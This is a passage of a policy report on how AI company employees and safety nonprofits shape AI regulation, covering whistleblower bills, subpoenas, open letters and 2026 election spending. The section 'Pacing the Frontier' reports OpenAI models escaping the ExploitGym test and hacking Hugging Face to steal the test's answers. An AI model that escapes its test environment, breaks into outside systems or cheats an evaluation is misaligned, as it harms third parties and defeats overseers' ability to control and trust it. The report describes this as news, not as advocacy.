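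In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons tried to add nearly identical protections, extended to cover contractors, to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. The measure was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. Like SB 53, it apparently would not protect a researcher who took concerns to METR.

### What keeps nonprofits quiet

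Employees of a nonprofit can call an AI company's chief executive reckless without risking their shares or, usually, their visa. But their organisations are more financially vulnerable, because many depend on a few donors, above all Coefficient Giving (known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy), whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. If one of these donors loses interest, a nonprofit may have to lay off half its staff. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying, and several AI safety groups lost money they had been counting on. Small groups rarely have the two years of savings that would let them risk offending a donor.

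US tax law also limits how much a charity can lobby. A charity that opts for the standard spending test may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, up to $1 million in total. A charity with a $2 million budget can therefore spend $250,000. Nonprofits can set up a sister organisation that lobbies without this cap, but its donors get no tax deduction. Companies face no cap. Testers such as METR also risk losing access to developers' models.

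OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas showed how a lawsuit can put pressure on a small group. In August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena for documents to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode, a nonprofit with about three full-time staff, was then one of three sponsors of SB 53 listed by the California State Assembly. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company that year.

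OpenAI issued the subpoenas while defending itself against Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to become a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed its restructuring. Encode denied that Musk funded it. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk had given $10 million to another recipient, the Future of Life Institute, a decade earlier. But it could have asked about Musk's money without demanding messages about a state bill.

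Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said his group received an even broader demand, for a list of everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He said the subpoena then made it practically impossible for the group to get insurance. Whatever OpenAI intended, anyone thinking of confiding in one of these groups now had to consider that a court might order the group to hand over the conversation. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

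### Why a warning from an employee persuades

People tend to believe a speaker who seems to be acting against their own interest. In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, students read a political candidate's speech in favour of environmental protection. It persuaded them more when they thought he had a business background or was addressing a business audience. They apparently reasoned that a candidate in that situation would take that position only if the facts were strong.

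A small calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and then hears a warning. How much the warning should raise that estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give it if the model were safe. The percentages below are invented.

| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Official's estimate after the warning |
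|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| An employee who risks dismissal | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| An employee whose company would gain from regulation | 30% | 20% | 27% |

If an employee who risks dismissal warns that a model is dangerous, the official's estimate of the probability that it is rises from 20% to about 71%, or (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03). A campaigner's warning is less persuasive because the official expected it anyway, even though the campaigner may be better informed and entirely honest. If the campaigner gave no warning, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 6%, whereas the employee's silence would lower it only to 15%. A nonprofit is therefore most persuasive when it reports that a model is less dangerous than people feared.

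The table also shows why opponents of regulation argue about motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to an essay by Jack Clark by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark is a co-founder and therefore an executive, but the charge easily extends to employees, who also own shares. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's staff lose little by giving a warning, and the official should use the third row of the table instead of the second.

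The economic argument is that rules have fixed costs. A yearly audit costing $1 million would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but 10% for one earning $10 million, so it could protect a large developer from new competitors. SB 53 largely avoids this by imposing its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for a compute limit, which could stop smaller companies from catching up with the leader.

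A shareholder's support for a proposal is weaker evidence in its favour when they stand to gain from it, though the proposal may still be right. Staff are most convincing when they ask for something that would burden their own employer more than its rivals, or that their employer's lobbyists are trying to remove.

Nonprofits face a similar accusation. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". An organisation that exists to reduce a danger has a reason to exaggerate it, because it would lose its donations if people stopped believing in the danger. Critics also point to the donors' own interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so opponents can portray the groups he funds as allies of that company.

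That evidence is weaker than the critics suggest. Donors mostly choose groups that already agree with them, so a nonprofit may share its donor's views without having changed its own. Stronger evidence would be a group that changed its position after receiving a grant, or one that regularly criticised every developer except the one in which its donor held shares. Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has a larger financial interest in the debate than most of the people he was describing.

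### Whom do people trust?

No published survey or experiment appears to compare developers' staff directly with independent safety organisations. Survey questions are mostly about "companies", which respondents probably take to mean executives and products. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 59% of 5,410 US adults and 55% of 1,013 AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, about 60% of those at universities held this view, compared with about 40% of those at private companies. The difference could mean that employers shape their staff's outlook or that distrustful people avoid working for companies.

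In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and confidence in technology companies and nonprofit AI research organisations was slightly lower. The survey's example of such a nonprofit was OpenAI, so the answers are weak evidence of how much people trust groups like Encode.

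The closest comparison is a 2017 survey in which the public relations firm Edelman asked people in 28 countries how credible they would find different sources of information about a company. Sixty per cent rated a company's technical expert as very or extremely credible, against 48% for an ordinary employee, 43% for a representative of a non-governmental organisation and 37% for a chief executive. If AI follows the same pattern, engineers have an advantage over nonprofits and a larger one over their own chief executives. But the survey is nearly ten years old and covered companies in general, and people may rate an employee who criticises an employer differently from one who describes a product.

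There is even less evidence about officials. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff (2023) worked with a nonprofit think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI. Some emails offered expert information and others told a story about AI's effects. Both kinds led more legislators to click on links or sign up for a webinar than an email that only described the organisation, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. A nonprofit can therefore get a legislator's attention without inside knowledge. Because the sender was always the same, the experiment can't show whether an engineer's email would have done better.

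### People who change sides

Paul Christiano helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Its testing team, led by another former OpenAI researcher, Beth Barnes, later became METR. In 2024 the US government appointed Christiano to lead AI safety at its new testing institute. Before taking the post, he resigned from the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Some staff at the institute's parent agency reportedly objected to the appointment because of his ties to the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work.

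Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he took the board seat that came with the grant. After years of directing money to AI safety nonprofits, he joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

Such moves do spread expertise. Someone who has trained models knows what to ask a company and how the company might avoid answering, which may be why the UK's AI Security Institute hires from OpenAI and Google. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Supporters saw the fellowships as a remedy for understaffing, while critics thought they gave one donor influence over the people who draft the rules.

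People may also gain contacts from a job and use those more than what they learned there. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for access. No similar study exists for AI, where technical knowledge is scarcer and may account for more of a former employee's value.

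A nonprofit researcher or an official who hopes to work at Anthropic may soften criticism of it without noticing, so independence can be at risk before anyone changes jobs. Friendships can also threaten independence. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Christiano and Dario Amodei, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Readers could then judge the grant with those ties in mind. No general rule requires developers and nonprofits to disclose such ties when they hire from each other.

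## What did open letters from each group achieve?

A lone engineer who warns about a model may be fired, and officials can dismiss them as an eccentric. When a thousand colleagues sign the same warning, their employers will find it hard to fire them all. Nonprofit leaders can already speak fairly freely, but few officials know who they are, so they often collect signatures for their open letters from people officials do know.

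Five letters on the speed or danger of AI are the most useful for comparing the two groups.

| Date | Organiser | Signatories | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Over 30,000, including Elon Musk | Pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No pause |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | British and European leaders responded |
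| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 100,000 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | No ban |
| 28 July 2026 | Developers' employees, with help from two nonprofits | Over 1,300 | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; apparently no public White House reply |
| 30 July 2026 | Two nonprofits | 15 nonprofit leaders and policy specialists | A federal investigation of OpenAI's hacking incident | Apparently no public White House reply; House Democrats questioned OpenAI |

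### The nonprofits' letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but developers did not pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them. If so, whether developers paused is a poor measure of the letter's success. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote a letter in response, agreeing with some of Tegmark's worries and calling for a world summit on AI.

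The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and a week later he announced a summit on AI safety. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address, which is a modest but real case of agenda-setting. The summit is harder to credit to the statement, because Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a few days before the statement appeared.

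The chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic) all signed the extinction statement, which committed their companies to nothing. None of them signed the pause letter or the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The 2025 signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, but they had no power to stop companies from training AI models.

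### Pacing the Frontier

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder, probably an AI agent, had got into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had escaped from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Nolan reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

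The employees' statement appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It does not mention the hack, and getting people at four rival companies to agree on wording probably takes longer than a week, so the organisers may well have started before they knew about it. But the hack must have made signatures easier to collect. One Meta engineer who signed called the hack "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the statement. Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president who also signed, cited ExploitGym as part of her own evaluation work.

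The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people can control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

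The signatories did not ask for a pause, a compute limit or a new law, and they set no deadline. They also did not specify what would justify using the tools or who would decide. A government could satisfy the request with either a research grant or a treaty, so it is hard to tell when the signatories have succeeded. The policy researcher Tim Fist made a similar point and added that the statement offered no evidence likely to convince lawmakers.

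Some of this vagueness was useful. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether anyone should slow down yet. The signatories' comments suggest that many did so. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

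Employees signed the statement, but two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's private messages. OpenAI also contributed to the wording, but accounts of Altman's remarks to reporters differ on who was responsible. In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he credits OpenAI's researchers, whereas an earlier Axios story credits the company. If researchers wrote the text and management then adopted it, the staff influenced their employer, but if management edited the text before the staff signed it, management may have influenced the staff.

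*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that *Pacing the Frontier* opened with 1,134 signatures and had 1,324 by 2 August. A first-day copy of the letter lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the original signatories (267) were anonymous, even though the request was mild and two of the main employers openly supported it.

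Anthropic endorsed the statement and pointed to its own research on the subject. It had already called in June for a way to pause AI development, so its staff had little left to persuade it of. OpenAI said that the world might at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement" and offered to help with work led by the US government. The next day, Altman told reporters that he supported legislation to slow AI development. This was a bigger change, but Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) attributes it to the company's rogue agents.

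The 62 Meta employees may be the most informative signatories, because they took a public position that their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seemed to dislike. On the day the statement came out, he complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist had signed, though, which gave the others some protection.

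### What share of the staff signed?

Andrew Trask, a privacy researcher, estimated the shares on the evening of 28 July by counting how often each company's name appeared on the statement's website and dividing by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Estimated share | Signatures | LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
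| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn counts people who say they work at a company, which can include contractors and former employees with outdated profiles, and it leaves out staff without profiles. Anthropic's own figure of about 5,300 employees at the end of September is lower than LinkedIn's figure for July, even though the company was growing fast. The true share at Anthropic was therefore probably above 10%.

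The Google estimate, by contrast, is probably too high. The 199 signatories include people from Google Cloud and elsewhere in the company, while 10,219 looks like the headcount of Google DeepMind alone. If 60 of them worked outside DeepMind, its share would fall to 1.4%. Dividing all 199 by Google's whole workforce would give about 0.1%. Searching a web page for a company's name may also pick up mentions in the comments, although this would change the totals only slightly.

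These figures would not measure opinion even if the headcounts were exact. The list had been public for only a day, and thezvi suspected that the organisers had concentrated on senior people. Someone who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or not seen the letter. The gap between Anthropic and Google doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried as Google's, since an Anthropic employee could follow the chief executive and several co-founders in signing.

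### A nonprofit letter about the same incident

On 30 July, two days after the employees' statement appeared, 15 nonprofit leaders and policy specialists wrote to President Trump about the Hugging Face hack, which they called a "warning shot" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, led the group.

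The signatories wanted the federal government, with help from independent auditors, to investigate how the breach occurred, whether OpenAI's safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. They hoped the findings would support government rules on testing, incident reports and the release of dangerous models. They sent copies to the acting attorney general, the commerce and homeland security secretaries and two White House technology officials. Specific officials could have acted on this request immediately, which was not true of the employees' request.

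The employees' statement got far more news coverage than the nonprofit leaders' letter. The AI Daily Brief lists stories about the statement by Bloomberg, NBC News, Reuters, Politico and *The Information*, and local television stations carried a CNN report. Some coverage misstated the request. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI development, when they had asked only for the means to slow it. The nonprofit leaders' letter seems to have attracted little coverage beyond the organisers' own announcement, MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*.

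The White House does not appear to have answered either letter publicly that summer. Officials there had also heard the employees' argument from Altman, who had discussed tools for pacing with them. If he persuaded anyone, at least part of the credit belongs to a company executive. The administration had long argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China, and in September Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

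Congress was more responsive, though mostly to the hack itself. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the hack when they introduced a bill to require "kill switches" for AI models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, cited it as a reason to give the government's testing centre more resources. Lieu also linked his bill to the employees' statement, which is the clearest sign that a legislator found the statement useful. But he cited the hack as well, and a kill switch shuts down one company's model, whereas the employees wanted a way to slow the whole field.

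On 31 July dozens of nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Steinhauser's alliance, also appealed directly to Congress, asking it to "immediately open a Congressional investigation" (Public Citizen, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*). FedScoop doubted that a Republican Congress would act on a request from mostly left-leaning organisations. Also on 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman about the incident. Their letter cited press reports, and they had probably begun preparing it before the nonprofits published theirs.

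Ten days later 29 House members, led by Greg Casar, sent Altman 23 questions and asked him to release the logs of the hack. Their text (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) overlaps considerably with the nonprofit leaders' letter. The members asked when OpenAI had discovered the breach, whether anyone had warned it and what it would change. They also called for hearings and a full investigation by Congress. They cited the companies' disclosures and news reports but neither open letter. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, had been calling for fuller disclosure since at least 24 July. The members could have written the same questions without the nonprofit leaders' letter.

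OpenAI answered Casar, who called the reply "insufficient" because it didn't include the logs. It also published a technical report in late August, and outside auditors published their own, so the nonprofit leaders got something like the independent audit they wanted, but from the company instead of the government. OpenAI was already working with outside organisations when their letter came out, so the letter probably didn't cause this either. Josh Hawley began a Senate inquiry in September, citing both the hack and new warnings from people at Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

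The employees' statement achieved more than the nonprofit leaders' letter, published two days later, but this doesn't show that staff have more influence, because the letters differed in other ways. The employees' statement had over a thousand signatures, including those of a famous chief executive and several chief scientists, while the nonprofits' letter had 15. The employees' statement was also novel because rivals had agreed with one another, and by the time the nonprofit leaders wrote, reporters had already covered a letter about AI risk that week. The requests differed too. An official can easily welcome research into pacing, but a federal investigation might embarrass a company that the administration works with. Encode, a nonprofit, also helped with the employees' statement and deserves some credit for its success. A fair test would send officials the same request with randomly assigned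 signatures.

### Would fifty employees support a halt?

In a 2025 debate on an online forum, a campaigner for a halt urged safety researchers at AI developers to say publicly that they would rather every company stopped, including their own. The campaigner argued that officials had noticed the researchers' silence and taken it as a sign that the danger could not be so great. A sceptic at Google DeepMind doubted that a few safety researchers would make any difference when Hinton had already spoken out and the companies' chief executives had not. The sceptic also said they would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, were willing to make such a statement.

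The campaigner agreed that 50 people might be hard to find, but thought that a dozen respected people at one company could make the opinion acceptable there. The sceptic preferred internal memos, because public criticism might make safety researchers lose their influence with senior managers.

The July statement had 867 named signatories on its first day, including the sceptic. This shows that hundreds of employees will publicly sign a statement about the danger of moving too fast. But the sceptic had doubted that they would support a halt, and the statement did not call for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". A few signatories went further in their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent. Far fewer than 50 wrote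 anything like that, although most left no comment.

The 2025 debate was about employees speaking without their employers' approval, but by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI supported the statement, and the hack had made concern about safety more respectable. Because Amodei had signed it, the statement doesn't show whether employees have influence when their chief executives stay silent. A harder test would be a call for a halt that no company had endorsed, with every signatory named.

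The statement may have made such a call easier to organise. An engineer who privately wants to slow down may keep quiet, assuming that few colleagues agree, even if a thousand others are doing the same. A public list of signatories lets them all see that others agree, and know that the others have seen it too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. He hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

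### Objections to the July statement

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American developers slowed themselves down. The question was especially relevant that month because Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download and modify, had just matched the best American ones. The signatories reply that they asked for an international effort because slowing down alone would not work. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. This answers Catalini only if China would agree and the United States could check that it complied, and nobody has shown either. But developing ways to check compliance does not require anyone to slow down, so Catalini's objection applies more to an American slowdown than to what the signatories requested.

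Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler complaint: "It is their company. They could just stop." His complaint applies more to Amodei than to the Anthropic recruiter who also signed. The usual reply is that one company stopping alone achieves little. If the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year, the rival catches up after two months and continues to advance. The leader has then given up a year of its own progress to delay the frontier by two months. An agreement among the companies would work better, but Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that it could break antitrust law.

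Still, Sinofsky has a point. Altman said the hack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so a company can stop for a while when its leaders are frightened enough. Executives could also promise to slow down if named rivals did the same, and they would not have to act until the rivals agreed. An executive who signs a letter to the government without making such a promise could have done more.

Other critics think large developers want to keep smaller ones out. With no rule to examine, nobody can say who would gain. Some signatories shared the concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power. The suspicion is reasonable and justifies examining any eventual rule carefully, but it is a weak argument against studying the options.

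Two readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether such a letter can change policy at all. One thought it could not, because employees' letters work by putting pressure on management, and Washington did not want to share control of AI with international bodies. The White House's silence fits this view. The other reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful. This reader explained that policymakers know they can't judge the technical questions themselves, so a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting. Lieu did use the statement, which fits this second view.

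Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. He welcomed the statement and praised its frankness about automated research, but objected that it was too mild. It begins by describing a good outcome from AI as "not guaranteed", whereas Soares argues that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. Engineers with such doubts about a bridge, he says, would close it.

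He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because the public would take it to mean models that break out of tests, while many signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. The statement also mentions security measures and oversight, but he thought these would not control a self-improving superintelligence. He would have preferred it to say plainly that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

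Thezvi agreed that Soares's version was better, but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. Nonprofits make the same compromise. The letter of 30 July, which Soares signed, warns Trump of "increasingly severe risks" to business, national security and the public, but does not mention extinction. Amodei and Altman both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that did mention extinction, but it asked the government for nothing specific, which probably made the word easier to accept.

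## How does each group use money in politics?

In the two years before the November 2026 congressional elections, AI companies, their executives, their staff and safety campaigners all spent money to influence the results. AI super PACs alone spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

### The ways to give

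US law treats money differently depending on who gives it and who decides how to spend it.

| Channel | Who can give | Main limit | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard money (donations to a candidate's campaign) | Individuals and some committees | $3,500 per person for each election, so $7,000 for a primary and a general election | The candidate |
| Company committee | Mainly the company's employees | $5,000 a year from each person, and $5,000 to each candidate per election | The committee |
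| Super PAC | Individuals, companies and nonprofits | No cap, but no coordination with candidates | The super PAC |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Anyone, usually without public disclosure | Elections may not be its main activity | The nonprofit |

Companies cannot legally give their own money to federal candidates, which is why company political action committees exist. Anthropic set up a committee called AnthroPAC in April 2026, while OpenAI has none. Ordinary charities, including most research and testing nonprofits, cannot legally support or oppose candidates.

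A dollar of hard money is usually worth more to a candidate than a dollar spent by a super PAC. The campaign can use it for staff or rallies. Shortly before an election, broadcasters must also sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates, while super PACs pay the market price. A super PAC can also run a clumsy advertisement that the candidate can't stop. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, says in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first.

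An employee can give a single candidate at most $7,000, so these donations stay small. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC. More than 3,500 employees would each have to give one candidate the maximum to match that.

Leading the Future is the centre of one of two rival networks. It wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI, and it spends through one super PAC for Democrats (Think Big) and another for Republicans (American Mission). Common Dreams reports that its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state-level regulation. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It also has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and a super PAC for each party.

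### What the staff gave

Transformer, a publication on AI policy whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, examined federal records of donations up to the end of March 2026. It found 302 donations from Anthropic employees, totalling more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, totalling more than $300,000. One donor listed under OpenAI, for $17,500, had left for Anthropic in 2024, and the records omit donors who have given less than $200.

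Anthropic's donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, so there were only about 70 of them. That is around 7% of Anthropic's workforce at the end of 2024, and little more than 1% of its workforce by September 2026. The median donor gave campaigns $6,500, and the three largest donors together gave about $285,000, nearly a third of the total. The money therefore reflects the views of a small, wealthy part of the staff. At OpenAI, many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety, so they may not be typical of their colleagues either.

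The two candidates who received the most money from Anthropic's staff had both written state AI laws. By the end of March, Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, had received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had received more than $110,000. By June, Bores had received $254,000 from 45 employees and Wiener about $200,000 from 34, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that examined filings from January 2025 onwards.

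Mission Local also counted gifts to super PACs, which were much larger. Five Anthropic employees together gave $2.2 million to Public First. A sixth, the researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. That was three times what 45 of Ziegler's colleagues had given to Bores directly. Google DeepMind's staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 of that was one engineer's donation to Public First.

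### Staff and executives on the same side, or not

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million, less than half of what the five employees gave. Since he and the employees all supported the same network, the donations don't show whether the staff would have opposed him if they had disagreed.

Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 in hard money while Brockman, an OpenAI executive, was funding Leading the Future, which campaigned against Bores. One gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and two gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, both super PACs that supported Bores. Employees also gave $93,000 to Wiener, whose earlier AI bill OpenAI's management had opposed. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing". Li thought such donors probably felt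 secure in their jobs.

OpenAI's policy is that employees may donate as they like and speak only for themselves when they do. Donations by its staff add up to about $584,000. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was more than 40 times as large, and they gave about the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

Other large donors to Leading the Future did not work for frontier developers. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Totals for "AI industry" money can mislead because donors on both sides have ties to AI companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few key individuals gave over $180 million to political groups, but that total includes Anthropic's money, which went to a network that wants more regulation.

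### The Bores race

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler's retirement had left an open seat. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary, on 23 June 2026, effectively decided who would win. Leading the Future had chosen Bores as its first major target, and Public First and several smaller groups defended him.

Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups.

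| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Local | $13 million | $6 million | The two main networks, in filings up to June |
| Sataua | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | The two main networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All safety-minded super PACs, and Leading the Future |

The last row comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The gap between $15 million and $19 million is probably money from groups outside the Public First network, such as Dream NYC. Mission Local's figures are lower, probably because some late spending had not yet appeared in the filings. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined total for the two main networks at $21.3 million, between Mission Local's total and Sataua's. By every count, Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as Leading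 the Future.

Bores still finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Bores, but Lasher also supported AI regulation. Axios reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres.

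The $8 million may not have hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, who sympathised with him, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* published a poll that put him on 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. By then Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million attacking him, and a group on the other side had spent about $600,000 supporting him. The attacks may have made him better known. However, Public First Action supplied the poll, and a one-point lead is too small to mean much.

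The race does not establish whether campaign spending changes results. Lasher was the favourite from the start and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Bores might have done worse without his $19 million, or might have come second with half of it. No other primary that year had both networks competing on this scale, so there is little to compare it with.

Molly White, who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs were spending in Manhattan mainly to send a message to other candidates. Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect punishment if they regulated AI, and Public First wanted them to expect protection if they did.

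The model for this was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 and gained a reputation for ending its opponents' careers. Leading the Future doesn't seem to have gained a similar reputation. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Calvin said it had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians did not seem to fear it by the end. Encode has an interest in saying so, but the network's behaviour that autumn fits this view.

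### The general election

Leading the Future had about $34 million in cash on 26 October, yet it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races. Sledge found that just 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where a donor can win a politician's goodwill but can hardly change the result. These were some of the races in which the networks did take a side:

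| Race | Candidate | Main backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | American Mission and a pro-data-centre super PAC | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana's 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Conceded |
| Florida's 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida's 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
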